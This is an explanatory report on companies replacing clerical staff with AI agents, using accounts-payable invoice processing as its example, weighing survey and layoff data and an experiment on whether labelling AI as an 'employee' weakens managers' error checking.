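# Replacing staff and budget with AI, and the failures that go unmonitored afterwards

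## What changes when a company hands a person's work to AI?

Substitution means using an AI system so that an employer can cut a post or leave it unfilled, whereas under assistance the person stays in the post and works with the system's help. These systems are increasingly AI agents, which take actions in software towards a goal rather than only returning text. An agent can open a mailbox, fill in a form or change a database record. Some organisations have AI employees, which are agents with a standing role and often a name, a job description and a place on the organisational chart. A person in a post usually does more than the job description records, including catching mistakes.

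By late 2026 about a quarter of US businesses used AI of some kind, and agents had become common in large companies. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, found that 40 percent of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling agents, meaning they had moved beyond experiments and pilots. That share was up from 27 percent a year earlier, while at smaller organisations it stayed at 22 percent.

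The US Census Bureau asks firms every two weeks whether they have recently used AI in any business function. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the answers from the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the share answering "yes" rising from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 25.0 percent at the start of November 2026. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculated an average of 40.7 percent for firms with 250 or more employees over the six surveys to early October. Its closeness to McKinsey's 40 percent is a coincidence, because one employee's use of a chatbot can be enough for a "yes" to the Census question. Older Census figures can't be used to judge the trend, because the Bureau widened the question in November 2025 from "producing goods or services" to any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). The newest figures are also a little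 less reliable, because the Bureau replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question in October 2026. "Do not know" answers then rose from 9.6 to 13.9 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*.

### A clerk's job, on paper and in practice

Accounts payable is the office that pays a company's bills. When a supplier sends an invoice, a clerk enters it in the accounting software, compares it with the purchase order and the record of what arrived, assigns the cost to an account and puts the invoice forward for payment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* lists the duties of the wider occupation as posting transactions, assigning them to accounts, producing reports, checking figures for accuracy, and reconciling or reporting any differences. About 1.6 million people in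 the United States held these jobs in 2024, at a median wage of $49,210. The Bureau expects 94,300 fewer of the jobs by 2034 because software lets fewer people do the same work. It also expects about 170,000 openings a year as clerks retire or move to other occupations, so employers could in principle make the whole reduction by not replacing some of those who leave, without dismissing anyone.

Suppose a company passes this work to an AI agent that reads the invoices, matches them to orders and schedules the payments. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes a product of roughly this kind, an agent inside the accounting software Business Central that watches a mailbox for emails with PDF attachments. Text recognition extracts the supplier, dates and amounts from each PDF, and the agent looks for the supplier in the company's records. If it finds no confident match, it stops, and a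 designated employee, the agent supervisor, has to help. The supervisor can tell the agent to create a new supplier record, which the software blocks until a person releases it. The agent then proposes an account for each line of the invoice, based partly on earlier invoices from the same supplier, and presents a draft with notes on why it chose each value. The draft becomes a purchase invoice once someone finalises it.

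Microsoft's product does much less than the agent in the example. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, it only prepares drafts, and a person must approve each one before the invoice enters the books. It does not schedule payments. The overview lists anomaly detection and order matching as unsupported, although a Microsoft release plan put the matching of invoices, orders and receipts into public preview from January 2026.

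An experienced clerk also does things that nobody assigned. The clerk might notice that two supplier records with slightly different names share one bank account, or call a supplier because the price of printer toner has doubled since spring. The clerk might also hold back an invoice for a cleaning contract after hearing at lunch that the contract ended in March. These examples are invented, and it is hard to establish how often such things happen because they leave little trace in any record. Here, "informal checking" means noticing and correcting errors in the course of other work, when doing so isn't in the job description.

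Microsoft, which sells the agent, comes closest to acknowledging informal checking. It recommends that companies hide the agent's mailbox from suppliers and have employees forward the invoices, because those employees are then the first to spot potential fraud. It also notes that companies usually verify a new supplier and its bank account by phoning the supplier's finance department, that auditors in many places require this, and that the agent has no function for it. These safeguards depend on employees who look at incoming invoices and phone suppliers, so a company that has cut those employees has removed part of the arrangement Microsoft recommends.

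In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) use a term from organisation theory, the "zone of indifference", for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without critical thought. A clerk who rings about the toner has stepped outside that zone, since the invoice was formally in order and paying it would have broken no rule. They argue that in current AI systems, safety training and system instructions set the zone's boundary, and a system complies with any request that does not trigger a hard violation. They want designers to build in friction, so that an agent questions a request that is permissible but odd.

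Some informal checks would work better as formal ones. Software can compare the bank account numbers of all suppliers in seconds, every night, which no clerk will do. But a company can write a check into its software only if somebody knows that the clerk was making it. Even then, the software may lack the information it needs, as with the ended cleaning contract, where the fact that mattered was never in the invoice or the supplier file. The Microsoft FAQ says that the system "can't understand business context" the way people can.

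### Headcount, budget and delegation

The statement "We are replacing the clerk with AI" combines three decisions. The headcount decision is whether to cut the post or leave it unfilled. The budget decision is whether to move money to AI. The delegation decision is what the AI system may do on its own. Delegation means giving the system authority to do a task or make a decision, whether or not a person approves each result. A company can make any one of these decisions without the other two.

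A company can leave an invoice clerk's post empty and spread the work over the remaining staff, with no AI involved. If it dismisses the clerk and names AI as a reason, that is an AI-attributed layoff, whether or not AI does the work afterwards. Companies can also forgo hiring instead of laying people off. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that, among small firms responding to AI, forgone hires were roughly four times as common as layoffs.

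Companies can shift spending to AI without cutting staff. In McKinsey's survey, Tinkoff and colleagues found that 28 percent of respondents said their organisation spent more than a tenth of its information and communication technology budget on AI, and 60 percent expected AI investment to grow. Only 14 percent of those at organisations using AI said it had contributed to a smaller workforce over the past year, and two thirds reported little or no change. The money can come from software budgets instead of salaries. Nearly a third said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build the functions itself with AI coding tools.

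A company can delegate work to AI without cutting staff, for example by keeping its clerk but letting the agent post every invoice under $500 without approval. In a Deloitte survey of 3,500 business leaders, reported in IO+'s *AI is reshaping work, but businesses are slow to adapt* (2026), 40 percent of organisations let AI decide or act without human approval to some or a moderate extent. That is far more than the share that report AI-related job cuts in any of the surveys here, though the samples differ. How much authority AI should have depends largely on whether someone can undo the result. Tomašev and colleagues ask for stricter limits on irreversible tasks, such as executing a trade, than on reversible ones, such as drafting an email. Drafting an invoice is also reversible, but paying one into a fraudster's account is closer to executing a trade.

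These decisions affect one another. If the clerk's salary is to pay for the agent, the post has to go, and few people may then have time to read every draft, so the approval step starts to look like the next cost to remove. Microsoft already intends to make some of the steps in its process optional. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper based on a nationally representative survey, offers some statistical support for the link between these decisions. Firms that used AI in more business functions and invested more in its operation were more likely to report employment decreases. After accounting for those two factors, workers' own use of AI for their tasks had no significant link to such decreases. These findings are correlational, and AI-related decreases occurred in only 2 percent of firms, while 66 percent of AI users relied on it solely to help with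 tasks.

The gap between that 2 percent and McKinsey's 14 percent is probably due largely to who answered, since the Census sample represents all US employers, most of them small, while many of McKinsey's respondents work for large corporations. Both figures are lower than what managers expect. In 2025, 32 percent of McKinsey's respondents expected AI-related reductions within a year, more than double the share that later reported any, and 39 percent now expect them in the coming year. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on employment over the previous three years, but on average the executives predicted that it would cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three.

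### Errors that stop the work and errors that pass through it

Some errors are obvious. The agent cannot identify a supplier and stops, or the mailbox connection fails and unpaid suppliers begin to call. Others look like normal results. If the agent reads $1,480 as $1,840 or books a repair as office supplies, every field still contains a plausible value and the payment leaves on time. Microsoft's agent asks for help when it is uncertain, which helps with doubtful cases but does not catch mistakes made with high confidence. Complaints are also an uneven safeguard, because suppliers will usually report an underpayment but have less reason to report an overpayment.

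Whether anyone discovers an inconspicuous error depends on monitoring, which covers any regular activity that could reveal a wrong result: review, sampling, alerts, audits, or complaints that someone reads. Tomašev and colleagues classify monitoring as continuous, periodic or triggered by an event. For invoices, a monthly comparison with suppliers' statements would be periodic, and an alert on any price that has risen by half would be triggered by an event.

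An unmonitored failure is an error that no existing check could have revealed. The press often calls this a "silent failure", but that phrase is also used for errors that existing checks missed. If a supervisor approves two hundred drafts in an afternoon without reading them, monitoring existed and failed, perhaps through automation complacency, the tendency to check a system's output less when it is usually right. If nobody ever compares supplier records with one another, a duplicate supplier will go unnoticed however carefully the supervisor reads the drafts. The supervisor needs more time or fewer drafts, but finding the duplicate requires a new check.

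Detection lag is the time between the first wrong result and when the organisation learns of it. Suppose that, because of a duplicate record, an AI agent pays a $2,000 invoice twice on the third of every month, starting in March. If the company checks its payments against the supplier's statement on 31 March, it finds the error after 28 days, at a cost of $2,000. If it does not check and the auditors find the error on 30 November, the lag is 272 days and the cost is $18,000. The agent's accuracy score would be the same in both cases because the agent makes the same mistake.

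### From colleague to unnoticed error

A common worry about AI employees is that managers come to see an AI agent as a colleague, so the company cuts jobs and loses the informal checking that the people in those jobs did. Then, the worry goes, an error arises and nobody sees it. Each step in this causal chain needs its own evidence, because the story is plausible as a whole and it is easy to treat evidence for one step as evidence for all of them.

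To test whether managers make cuts because an AI system seems like a colleague, researchers need to show comparable managers the same system under different descriptions and compare their decisions. A survey of how many firms put AI agents on their organisational charts cannot establish this, because a firm under pressure to save money might both cut posts and give its software a name, without either causing the other.

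To notice that informal checking has been lost, a company has to know what people caught before they left, and few companies are likely to have written that down. The checking can survive a staff cut if the company keeps an experienced clerk to supervise the agent. Delegating invoices to an agent may end the checking even if the clerk keeps the job, because a clerk who no longer handles invoices no longer sees the odd price.

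Clerks misread invoices too, so the agent's error rate needs to be compared with theirs. If the agent makes far fewer mistakes, a company might lose its informal checking and still be better off. Microsoft says it tested its agent on hundreds of invoice scenarios against human reviewers, but the FAQ gives no results.

Evidence that errors go unseen has to come from documented cases that give dates and describe the monitoring in place. Such cases are biased towards errors that somebody eventually found, so the longest detection lags are missing from the record. The later links also do not depend on the earlier ones. A company that has only ever thought of its software as software can still delegate invoices to it, lose the checks a clerk made without being asked, and keep paying the same bill twice for nine months.

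## Does treating AI as a colleague change what managers decide and check?

### Where the impression comes from

People easily treat software that converses fluently as a person. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* that people have long responded socially to computers, robots and characters on a screen. Large language models, the systems behind current chatbots, have probably strengthened this habit. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) write in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* that working with such a model now resembles working in a human team.

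Companies that sell AI agents encourage people to think of them as colleagues. Microsoft has advertised agents as a way to "scale your team", and Amazon Connect, Amazon's software for call centres, has described the next phase of AI as "intelligent teammates". The bank BNY reports having "digital employees" on its payments team. *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a draft paper by Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), gives these examples and also contains the most direct experiment on the subject. The marketing has since grown. *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, an MIT Technology Review article by O'Donnell (2026), reports that between April and June 2026 Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released tools for managing teams of agents, many of which the companies advertise as digital colleagues.

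Describing AI as an employee has also met resistance. In summer 2024 the software company Lattice announced that it would onboard, train and manage AI "employees" like human workers. It withdrew part of the plan after criticism (Rogelberg, 2026, *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, Fortune). The criticism came after Lattice had laid off 15 percent of its staff.

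Employers also give AI agents names and job descriptions. A senior executive at a logistics company told Wiles and colleagues that its agent has a job description, a clear role and performance targets "just like anyone else". Wiles and colleagues call the agent Orion to protect the company's identity. *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass's article for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes another company whose agent is called Kevin. When something goes wrong, people there ask why Kevin made a mistake.

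An agent with a name and a title often runs on the same technology as one without. Wiles and colleagues give the invented example of "Heath Ledger", an AI employee in accounts payable with a job title and monthly performance reviews. It processes invoices much as Microsoft's agent does and can also schedule routine ones for the next payment run, but a manager must sign off before any money leaves. Although an unnamed tool could do all of this, the company has given this agent a standing role, which changes how its staff think of it.

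Wiles and colleagues surveyed 1,261 human resources and finance managers recruited through a commercial network of experts. Thirty-one percent said their organisation's leadership presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23 percent said AI agents appeared on an organisational or workflow chart. The share of firms doing this is probably lower than the share of managers reporting it, because large firms employ more managers and are more likely to put agents on their charts.

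Among the managers who reported agents on a chart, 31 percent worked for organisations with more than 10,000 employees, compared with 17 percent of the other managers. Technology and financial companies were also somewhat overrepresented. Of these managers, 51 percent reported that their organisation presented AI as a teammate and 76 percent that it presented AI as a tool, so many companies evidently use both descriptions. Yet 18 percent also reported that their organisation discouraged AI use, twice the share among the other managers. Some companies may send mixed messages. Some respondents may also agree with most statements put to them, in which case the 23 percent is too high.

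### The experiment with ALEX-3

About a week after the survey, Wiles and colleagues invited the same managers to a second session, and 857 took part. They excluded 44 who failed an attention check and analysed the remaining 813. Each manager had 20 minutes to review as many as they could of five documents with planted errors. Human resources managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budget documents.

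Managers in the same field received the same documents, with one of three introductions assigned at random. One group read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool. Another read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee that reported to them and appeared on their department's organisational chart. The third group read the same thing about Alex, a human employee.

The main measure of how well a manager checked the documents was the F1 score, which combines two simpler measures. Recall is the share of the planted errors that the manager found. Precision is the share of the manager's flags that marked a real error. The formula is

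F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags 12 passages, 8 of which contain real errors. Recall is 8/20 (0.40), precision is 8/12 (0.67), and F1 is 0.50. A manager who flagged every line would have perfect recall but low precision, and therefore a low F1.

Wiles and colleagues also measured escalation, meaning whether managers asked for another person to review the documents. Almost all of them did when nothing was at stake, so the researchers offered the choice again with a small reward at stake. Managers who requested another review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lost three if they had caught more than half. In the reference group, requests fell from about 98 percent to about 45 percent. The researchers used this second version as their main measure of escalation. Each manager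 also divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the organisation's leadership and the AI system.

Across all 813 managers, the AI-employee label had no statistically significant effect on the main outcomes. Effects appeared only among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on an organisation chart. The table shows results for both groups, relative to the AI-tool label.

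| Outcome | All managers: AI tool | All managers: change with AI employee | Agents on chart: AI tool | Agents on chart: change with AI employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.48 | −0.003 | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Recall | 0.41 | −0.003 | 0.37 | −0.07 |
| Costly escalation | 46% | +2 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Responsibility: self | 59 | −1 | 51 | −9 |
| Responsibility: AI system | 14 | +3 | 19 | +8 |

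In relative terms, the F1 score fell by about 16 percent in organisations that put agents on the organisation chart, and costly escalation rose by 44 percent. Even when managers believed they had used an ordinary tool, they missed about six errors in ten. A manager's review is therefore a fairly weak replacement for the checks of a departed clerk, whether the company calls the agent a tool or a colleague.

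Wiles and colleagues attribute the effects to how managers assign responsibility. If a manager drafts a budget with a tool, any errors are the manager's own, much like errors in a spreadsheet. If an employee drafts it, the manager is supervising someone else's work, and it seems natural to blame that employee for mistakes. Wiles told the trade publication HRD that this is like calling a spreadsheet Steve, and that at some point you might become convinced Steve made the mistake (HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*).

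An employer can retrain, reassign or discipline a human subordinate, but none of this works on an AI system. This creates what Wiles and colleagues call an "accountability wedge", a gap between who people feel is responsible for AI work and who can be held responsible for it. One manager told them that nobody would give the AI a poor performance review or withhold its bonus after an error, but that "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". In organisations that list AI agents on their organisation chart, managers who read about an AI tool gave the system 19 of the 100 responsibility points. Those who read about an AI employee gave it about 27, and the manager's own share was about 42 instead of 51. These points measure who managers feel is responsible, and the law may allocate responsibility quite differently.

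The rise in escalation is harder to interpret. Matthew Kropp of Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a co-author of the draft, described it to Fortune as "passing the buck", because it creates work for someone else. But the managers caught well under half of the errors on average, so most of them had good reason to ask for another review. Wiles and colleagues also measured how often managers' decisions about escalating matched the quality of their own reviews. In organisations with agents on a chart, the AI-employee label improved this match by about 17 percentage points, which suggests that these managers were partly aware that they were checking less well.

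Whether this makes up for the weaker checking depends on who receives the documents next. A company with a competent second reviewer might end up with fewer errors overall, though it would spend more working time. A company that has cut the second reviewer's post has only the weaker check.

### Hiring, budgets and delegation

The AI-employee label had almost no effect on managers' willingness to spend money on AI instead of people. Wiles and colleagues asked the managers to choose between hiring more staff and investing the same amount in the AI system. Among managers who read about an AI tool and whose organisations had no agents on a chart, 89 percent chose the AI system. The label changed this share by a percentage point or less, whether or not their organisation had agents on a chart. If a colleague-like impression led managers to cut jobs, the label should have made them more likely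 to choose the AI system.

Nearly nine in ten managers preferred the AI system even when it was presented as just a tool, which is evidence against the idea that seeing AI as a colleague drives budget decisions. The average effect of the label was half a percentage point, and the standard error in the draft implies that the true effect is probably between a fall of 5 points and a rise of 6. The estimate is much less certain for organisations with AI agents on their organisation chart, where the study could have missed an effect of 10 points in either direction.

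The label also could not have raised the share of managers choosing AI by more than 11 percentage points, because 89 percent already chose it. The managers were unusually enthusiastic, with about 90 percent of the reference group excited about AI's potential to improve productivity. A sample with more doubters might have been easier to persuade. The managers were also deciding whether to add staff to a fictional team, which is much easier than deciding to dismiss someone they know.

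Wiles and colleagues asked managers what authority they would give an assistant like the one in the experiment. In the reference group, 41 percent favoured letting it make at least some decisions without human intervention. The share was 25 points higher among managers who had read about Alex, the human employee. The AI-employee label raised it by only about 6 points, which was not statistically significant. Managers did not give ALEX-3 the same authority as Alex, although both had the same place on the chart and the same six months in the team.

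The delegation result is less conclusive than the budget result, because an increase of 6 points with a standard error of 4 is compatible with both no effect and an increase of 13 points. Buteau's *AI Delegation Is a Management Choice Not a Capability Test* describes a separate experiment that gave some company founders optimistic information about AI's performance and others pessimistic information. The optimistic information increased willingness to delegate to AI alone by about 4 points. The two experiments measured delegation differently, but the comparison suggests that even direct evidence about performance changes delegation only slightly, and that the ALEX-3 experiment was too small to rule out an effect of that size. Buteau adds that founders with similar beliefs about what AI could do still differed widely in how much they would delegate.

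*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), a survey experiment with firms, examined how the complexity of a task affects the risk of automation. After reading about a task, 1,359 firms rated how important it was for a human to critically review AI output for it. A firm can decide to cut a post because it judges the task simple enough to automate, without anyone thinking of the software as a colleague.

No experiment has yet shown that managers cut headcount because an AI seems like a colleague, so an explanation of the cuts should probably start with the reasons executives give. The hypothesis may still be true in a form that this experiment could not test. A manager who has given an agent feedback every week for a year, and has seen it answer messages in the team's chat, may form an impression that a paragraph of instructions cannot produce. Managers setting real budgets also face pressure from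 above and objections from colleagues. Nobody appears to have followed managers through such a period with one group using a named agent and another using the same agent without a name.

### How far to trust the result on checking

The result on checking comes from a small group. If 23 percent of the 813 managers had agents on a chart, as in the original survey, the group is about 190 people, or just over 60 for each of the three labels. The F1 score is based on even fewer, because 100 of the 813 managers did not submit a review that the researchers could score.

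With groups of this size, chance can produce large differences. The figures in the draft show 90 percent intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95 percent ones and make an effect look more certain. The important comparison is between the label's effect in organisations with agents on a chart and its effect in the others. For the F1 score, the difference between these effects is 0.084, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.16, which only just excludes zero. For the manager's own share of responsibility, the difference is about 10 points, and the 95 percent interval includes zero. The evidence is strongest for escalation, where the difference is 25 points, with an interval of about 8 to 42.

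Wiles and colleagues registered their outcomes in advance, but the draft does not state that they also registered the division by organisational chart. Researchers who can divide a sample in many ways will sometimes find an effect in one subgroup by luck. Wiles and colleagues did have a theoretical reason for this division, which is that a label should matter more where the company has already made it credible. They also divided the managers by daily AI use, by firm size and by whether they worked in technology, and none of these divisions produced the same pattern. That makes it less likely that the chart is merely a sign of a large or technically minded company, but the result could still be due to luck.

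The researchers relied on managers' own reports of whether their companies put agents on their charts, rather than assigning this at random. The managers who reported such charts differed from the rest in several ways, including seniority. The label might affect these managers because the chart has made AI employees credible, as Wiles and colleagues believe, or because of something else about the managers or their workplaces.

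About a third of the original participants did not return for the experiment. The three groups were well balanced at registration but differed somewhat by the time of the analysis. For instance, 56 percent of the AI-tool group worked for companies with more than 1,000 employees, compared with 47 percent of the AI-employee group. These imbalances are modest, and it isn't clear which way they would bias the results.

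The introductions differed in more than the label. Managers in the tool group read that they had produced the drafts themselves, with a tool they had only recently started using, while ALEX-3 had been in the team for six months. A manager might reasonably check a new tool's output more carefully than that of a system already used for six months, whether or not anyone calls it an employee. The comparison with the human Alex is weak evidence against this explanation, since he had also been there for six months and managers checked his documents about as well as those from the tool. But managers may view six months' service differently in a person than in software. A better test would give the tool and the AI employee the same history.

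The draft is dated 13 March 2026 and marked as preliminary. HRD reports that a later version, *Putting AI on the Org Chart: Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*, appeared in July with the same central result, which was little effect for most managers but a fall of about 16 percent in error detection where AI agents already appear on an org chart.

Many readers will know the study from a simpler account, *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, which Kropp, Bedard and colleagues published in Harvard Business Review in May 2026. According to BCG's summary of that article, managers identified 18 percent fewer errors when AI was framed as an employee, individual accountability fell by 9 percentage points and the AI's share rose by 8. The summary omits both the null result for all managers and the subgroup, but the 9 and 8 points match the draft's figures for managers with agents on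 a chart. The 18 percent is close to the fall in recall in that group, from 0.37 to about 0.30. Across all managers, recall fell by less than 1 percent.

O'Donnell repeats the 18 percent as a finding about people in general, and Rogelberg also describes the fall in error detection without mentioning the subgroup. Rogelberg adds that participants in the AI-employee group were 7 percent more concerned about AI replacing their roles, but in the March draft the label left concern about job security practically unchanged. The only link to that worry is a correlation in the earlier survey, where managers whose leaders described AI as a teammate were more anxious about their jobs. Krass reports that the differences among the full groups were statistically insignificant, but also claims that managers checked most carefully when they believed a person had done the work. In the March draft, average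 F1 scores for the human employee and the AI tool were almost identical.

### Experiments with different results

Some experiments seem to contradict the finding that people shift responsibility onto an AI colleague. In four studies with about 1,800 participants from the online panel Prolific, Nyilasy and colleagues found that people took more responsibility when their partner was an AI system than when it was another person. In the first study, 302 participants imagined processing bank loans in a team of two, then read that an audit had found their team responsible for discriminatory lending, with no indication of which member was at fault. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants with an AI partner rated their own responsibility at 48 on average, and those with a human partner at 41.

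The other studies found larger differences, of 9 to 14 points, including when participants judged somebody else's team and when the mistake was only a filing error. The severity of the harm made no significant difference. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to perceived autonomy: participants thought the AI had less freedom to act differently, so they assigned more of the responsibility to the person. In the second study, this perception accounted for a little under half of the effect. Neither a perceived threat to participants' self-worth nor beliefs about whether the AI had a mind explained the effect.

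None of the four studies was preregistered, and all used imagined loan cases. Their consistency still counts in their favour, and the effect is larger in most of them than in the first study, where it was only just significant.

Much of the apparent conflict disappears because the two studies made different comparisons. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human one, while the main result in the ALEX-3 experiment comes from comparing an AI employee with an AI tool. A manager could feel more responsible beside an AI employee than beside a human colleague, and still feel less responsible than when using a tool. The ALEX-3 data weakly support this. In organisations without agents on a chart, managers gave themselves about 4 points more responsibility when the drafter was ALEX-3 than when it was Alex, although this difference was not statistically significant. In organisations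 with agents on a chart, they gave themselves about 6 points less with ALEX-3 than with Alex. If that reversal holds up in a larger sample, the two studies do disagree there.

People's answers may also depend on when they are asked. Participants in the loan studies learned that serious harm had occurred and had to decide who should answer for it, whereas the managers divided responsibility after a routine review, before anyone had pointed to an error. A person may feel little responsibility while approving a document and a great deal after an audit. For a company that wants to catch errors early, the feeling during approval matters more, and the loan studies did not measure checking.

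Hou and colleagues tested whether human-like language alone changes what people think of AI. They asked 800 Prolific users in the United States to read seven or eight pages about either large language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. Each text had a human-like version and a plain version. For example, the human-like version described how nobody fully understands the way the models "think", while the plain version referred to the mechanisms behind them. Participants answered questions before and after reading, including who was responsible for harm caused by AI and whether AI would replace human workers. The analysis covered the 718 who passed a reading test.

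The human-like wording made no substantial difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no effect" and "some effect", so their result is evidence that any immediate effect is small or absent, which a non-significant result alone would not be. Articles warning of the dangers of AI did change the views of a separate group of 100 people, so the method could detect a change. Two earlier experiments they cite also found no overall effect of human-like or trust-related language on judgements of AI products.

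These participants were members of the public reading about AI in general, and they had no agent to supervise. Still, the result fits the null average in the ALEX-3 experiment, and human-like words on their own seem to have little effect, at least in one sitting. If the subgroup result is real, the words start to matter when an employer has also put the AI on the organization chart and given it a defined role, and perhaps when staff have had months to get used to it. Hou and colleagues likewise leave open whether repeated exposure has an effect that doesn't show up in a single session.

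The advice companies receive about AI agents also differs more in wording than in substance. *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* (Fuller, 2026) recommends treating agents less like new technology and more like employees, which sounds like the opposite of the title Kropp and colleagues chose. Fuller wants defined roles, regular evaluation and explicit accountability, with people responsible for oversight. Wiles and colleagues want minimum standards for review and a human owner who answers for each agent's work. Kropp told Fortune that companies may name their agents and list them on charts if they manage the effects on staff. It is plausible that a named owner restores careful checking, but this is untested. The experiment could easily include another group, whose members read that ALEX-3 is an AI employee and that they personally will answer for its errors.

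## On what grounds do companies cut posts and move money to AI?

Executives who cut posts or stopped hiring because of AI mostly cite what they expect the technology to do. Thomas Davenport of Babson College and Laks Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries for the Return on AI Institute, an advisory firm they co-founded. The institute's press release, *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (2026), reports that only 2 percent of organisations had made large cuts tied to AI they were already using. Nearly 90 percent had reduced or frozen hiring in anticipation of later productivity gains. Human Resources Director's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* adds that 60 percent had cut headcount in anticipation.

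The "thirty times" is apparently 60 percent divided by 2 percent, and it overstates the contrast. The 2 percent covers only large cuts, whereas the 60 percent seems to include cuts of any size. According to the sentence that Human Resources Director quotes from the report, the 60 percent also includes both "actual or planned" reductions. A company that cut three posts after its invoice agent had worked well for a year would not be in the 2 percent, but one that was only planning to cut three posts in anticipation of AI could be in the 60 percent. Comparing only large cuts would probably give a ratio well below thirty, though more companies would very likely still have cut in anticipation.

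About 45 percent of these executives said they got a great deal of value from AI, and another 45 percent said a moderate amount. But only 9 percent named generative AI, the kind behind current chatbots and agents, as their most valuable type. Half named analytical AI and 40 percent named rule-based automation, both of which companies have used for decades. So an executive who reports value from AI may be thinking of a forecasting model from 2015, while freezing posts because of an agent that is still in a pilot. The institute sells advice on measuring the value of AI, and its partner Scaled Agile sells training, so both stand to gain if companies follow the report's advice to measure and train more.

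Other surveys have found much smaller effects. Most of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed reported that AI had had no effect on employment, and 89 percent reported none on productivity, measured as sales per employee. These answers are hard to reconcile with 60 percent of organisations cutting headcount. Differences in sampling probably explain much of the gap. Yotzov and colleagues worked with central banks to recruit a representative range of firms, and in the United States and Britain they confirmed each participant's position by telephone and paid nobody. They warn that as many as 80 percent of participants in paid online surveys of senior executives can be impostors. The wording of the questions may also matter, since an executive who has left posts empty while waiting for AI could honestly answer that AI has had no effect yet.

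The same executives predicted a fall in employment over the next three years that amounts to about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries, and they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent. American employees who answered the same questions expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent. Neither group has much experience to base its predictions on. The executives used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week.

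*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 750 finance executives, also found little sign of a near-term fall in overall employment. Large companies expected reductions and small ones modest gains, and routine clerical roles were shrinking relative to skilled technical ones. Firms are investing ahead of these effects. According to the Richmond Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026), nearly 60 percent of the surveyed firms invested in AI in 2025 and 80 percent planned to in 2026. John Graham, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains executives perceive are more wished for than realised.

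### What the layoff count records

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find new work, counts the job cuts that US employers announce each month and records the reasons they give. Its count is the usual source for the number of layoffs attributed to AI. The total for all cuts through November comes from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. The AI figures for November and the year come from *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), an article on a German stock-market site, and the figures through July come from Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). The figures for August to October are calculated by subtraction.

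| Period in 2026 | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to July | 477,033 | 112,713 | 24% |
| August to October | 140,156 | 8,688 | 6% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

The swing in job cuts attributed to AI more likely reflects when a few large employers published their plans and which reason they chose to give, since AI did not become less capable in August and recover in November. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, puts the November figure at more than 16 times October's. *US firms announce fewest October job cuts in three years* (2026), from The Business Times, reports that by October, market and economic conditions had overtaken AI as the reason employers gave most often in 2026.

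Job cuts that companies attributed to AI rose by 160 percent compared with the first eleven months of 2025, while all announced cuts fell by 41 percent. AI's share of announced cuts therefore grew from about 5 percent to 21 percent. Part of that increase is unrelated to AI. Government cuts were exceptionally high in 2025 and then fell by 92 percent, which accounts for more than half of the decline in the total.

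Some of the newest cuts are planned for years from now. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that in November consumer goods makers and insurers were citing AI and "tying AI and automation to long-term plans", according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Blumenfeld mentions that Procter & Gamble announced plans that month to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. The firm counts announcements, so a plan like this can enter the total long before anyone leaves, and before the company knows how well the automation will work.

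The count also leaves out posts that employers quietly leave empty, which may account for most of AI's effect on jobs. Elena Magrini of the labour-market firm Lightcast told Human Resources Director that her firm does not see AI replacing workers en masse in the labour data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds no large-scale losses in overall employment, but reports that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen nearly 20 percent since 2024. If companies were hiring fewer people but keeping most of their existing staff, the fall would be concentrated among the youngest workers, as it is here, but weak demand for software could also explain this.

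### Performance, expectations, investors and excuses

A company that announces a cut "because of AI" may have measured what its AI system does and found that the company needs fewer people. It may also be counting on an improvement that has not happened yet, trying to satisfy investors, or giving a modern reason for a cut it would have made anyway. The press release could be the same in every case, and a company can have several of these reasons at once.

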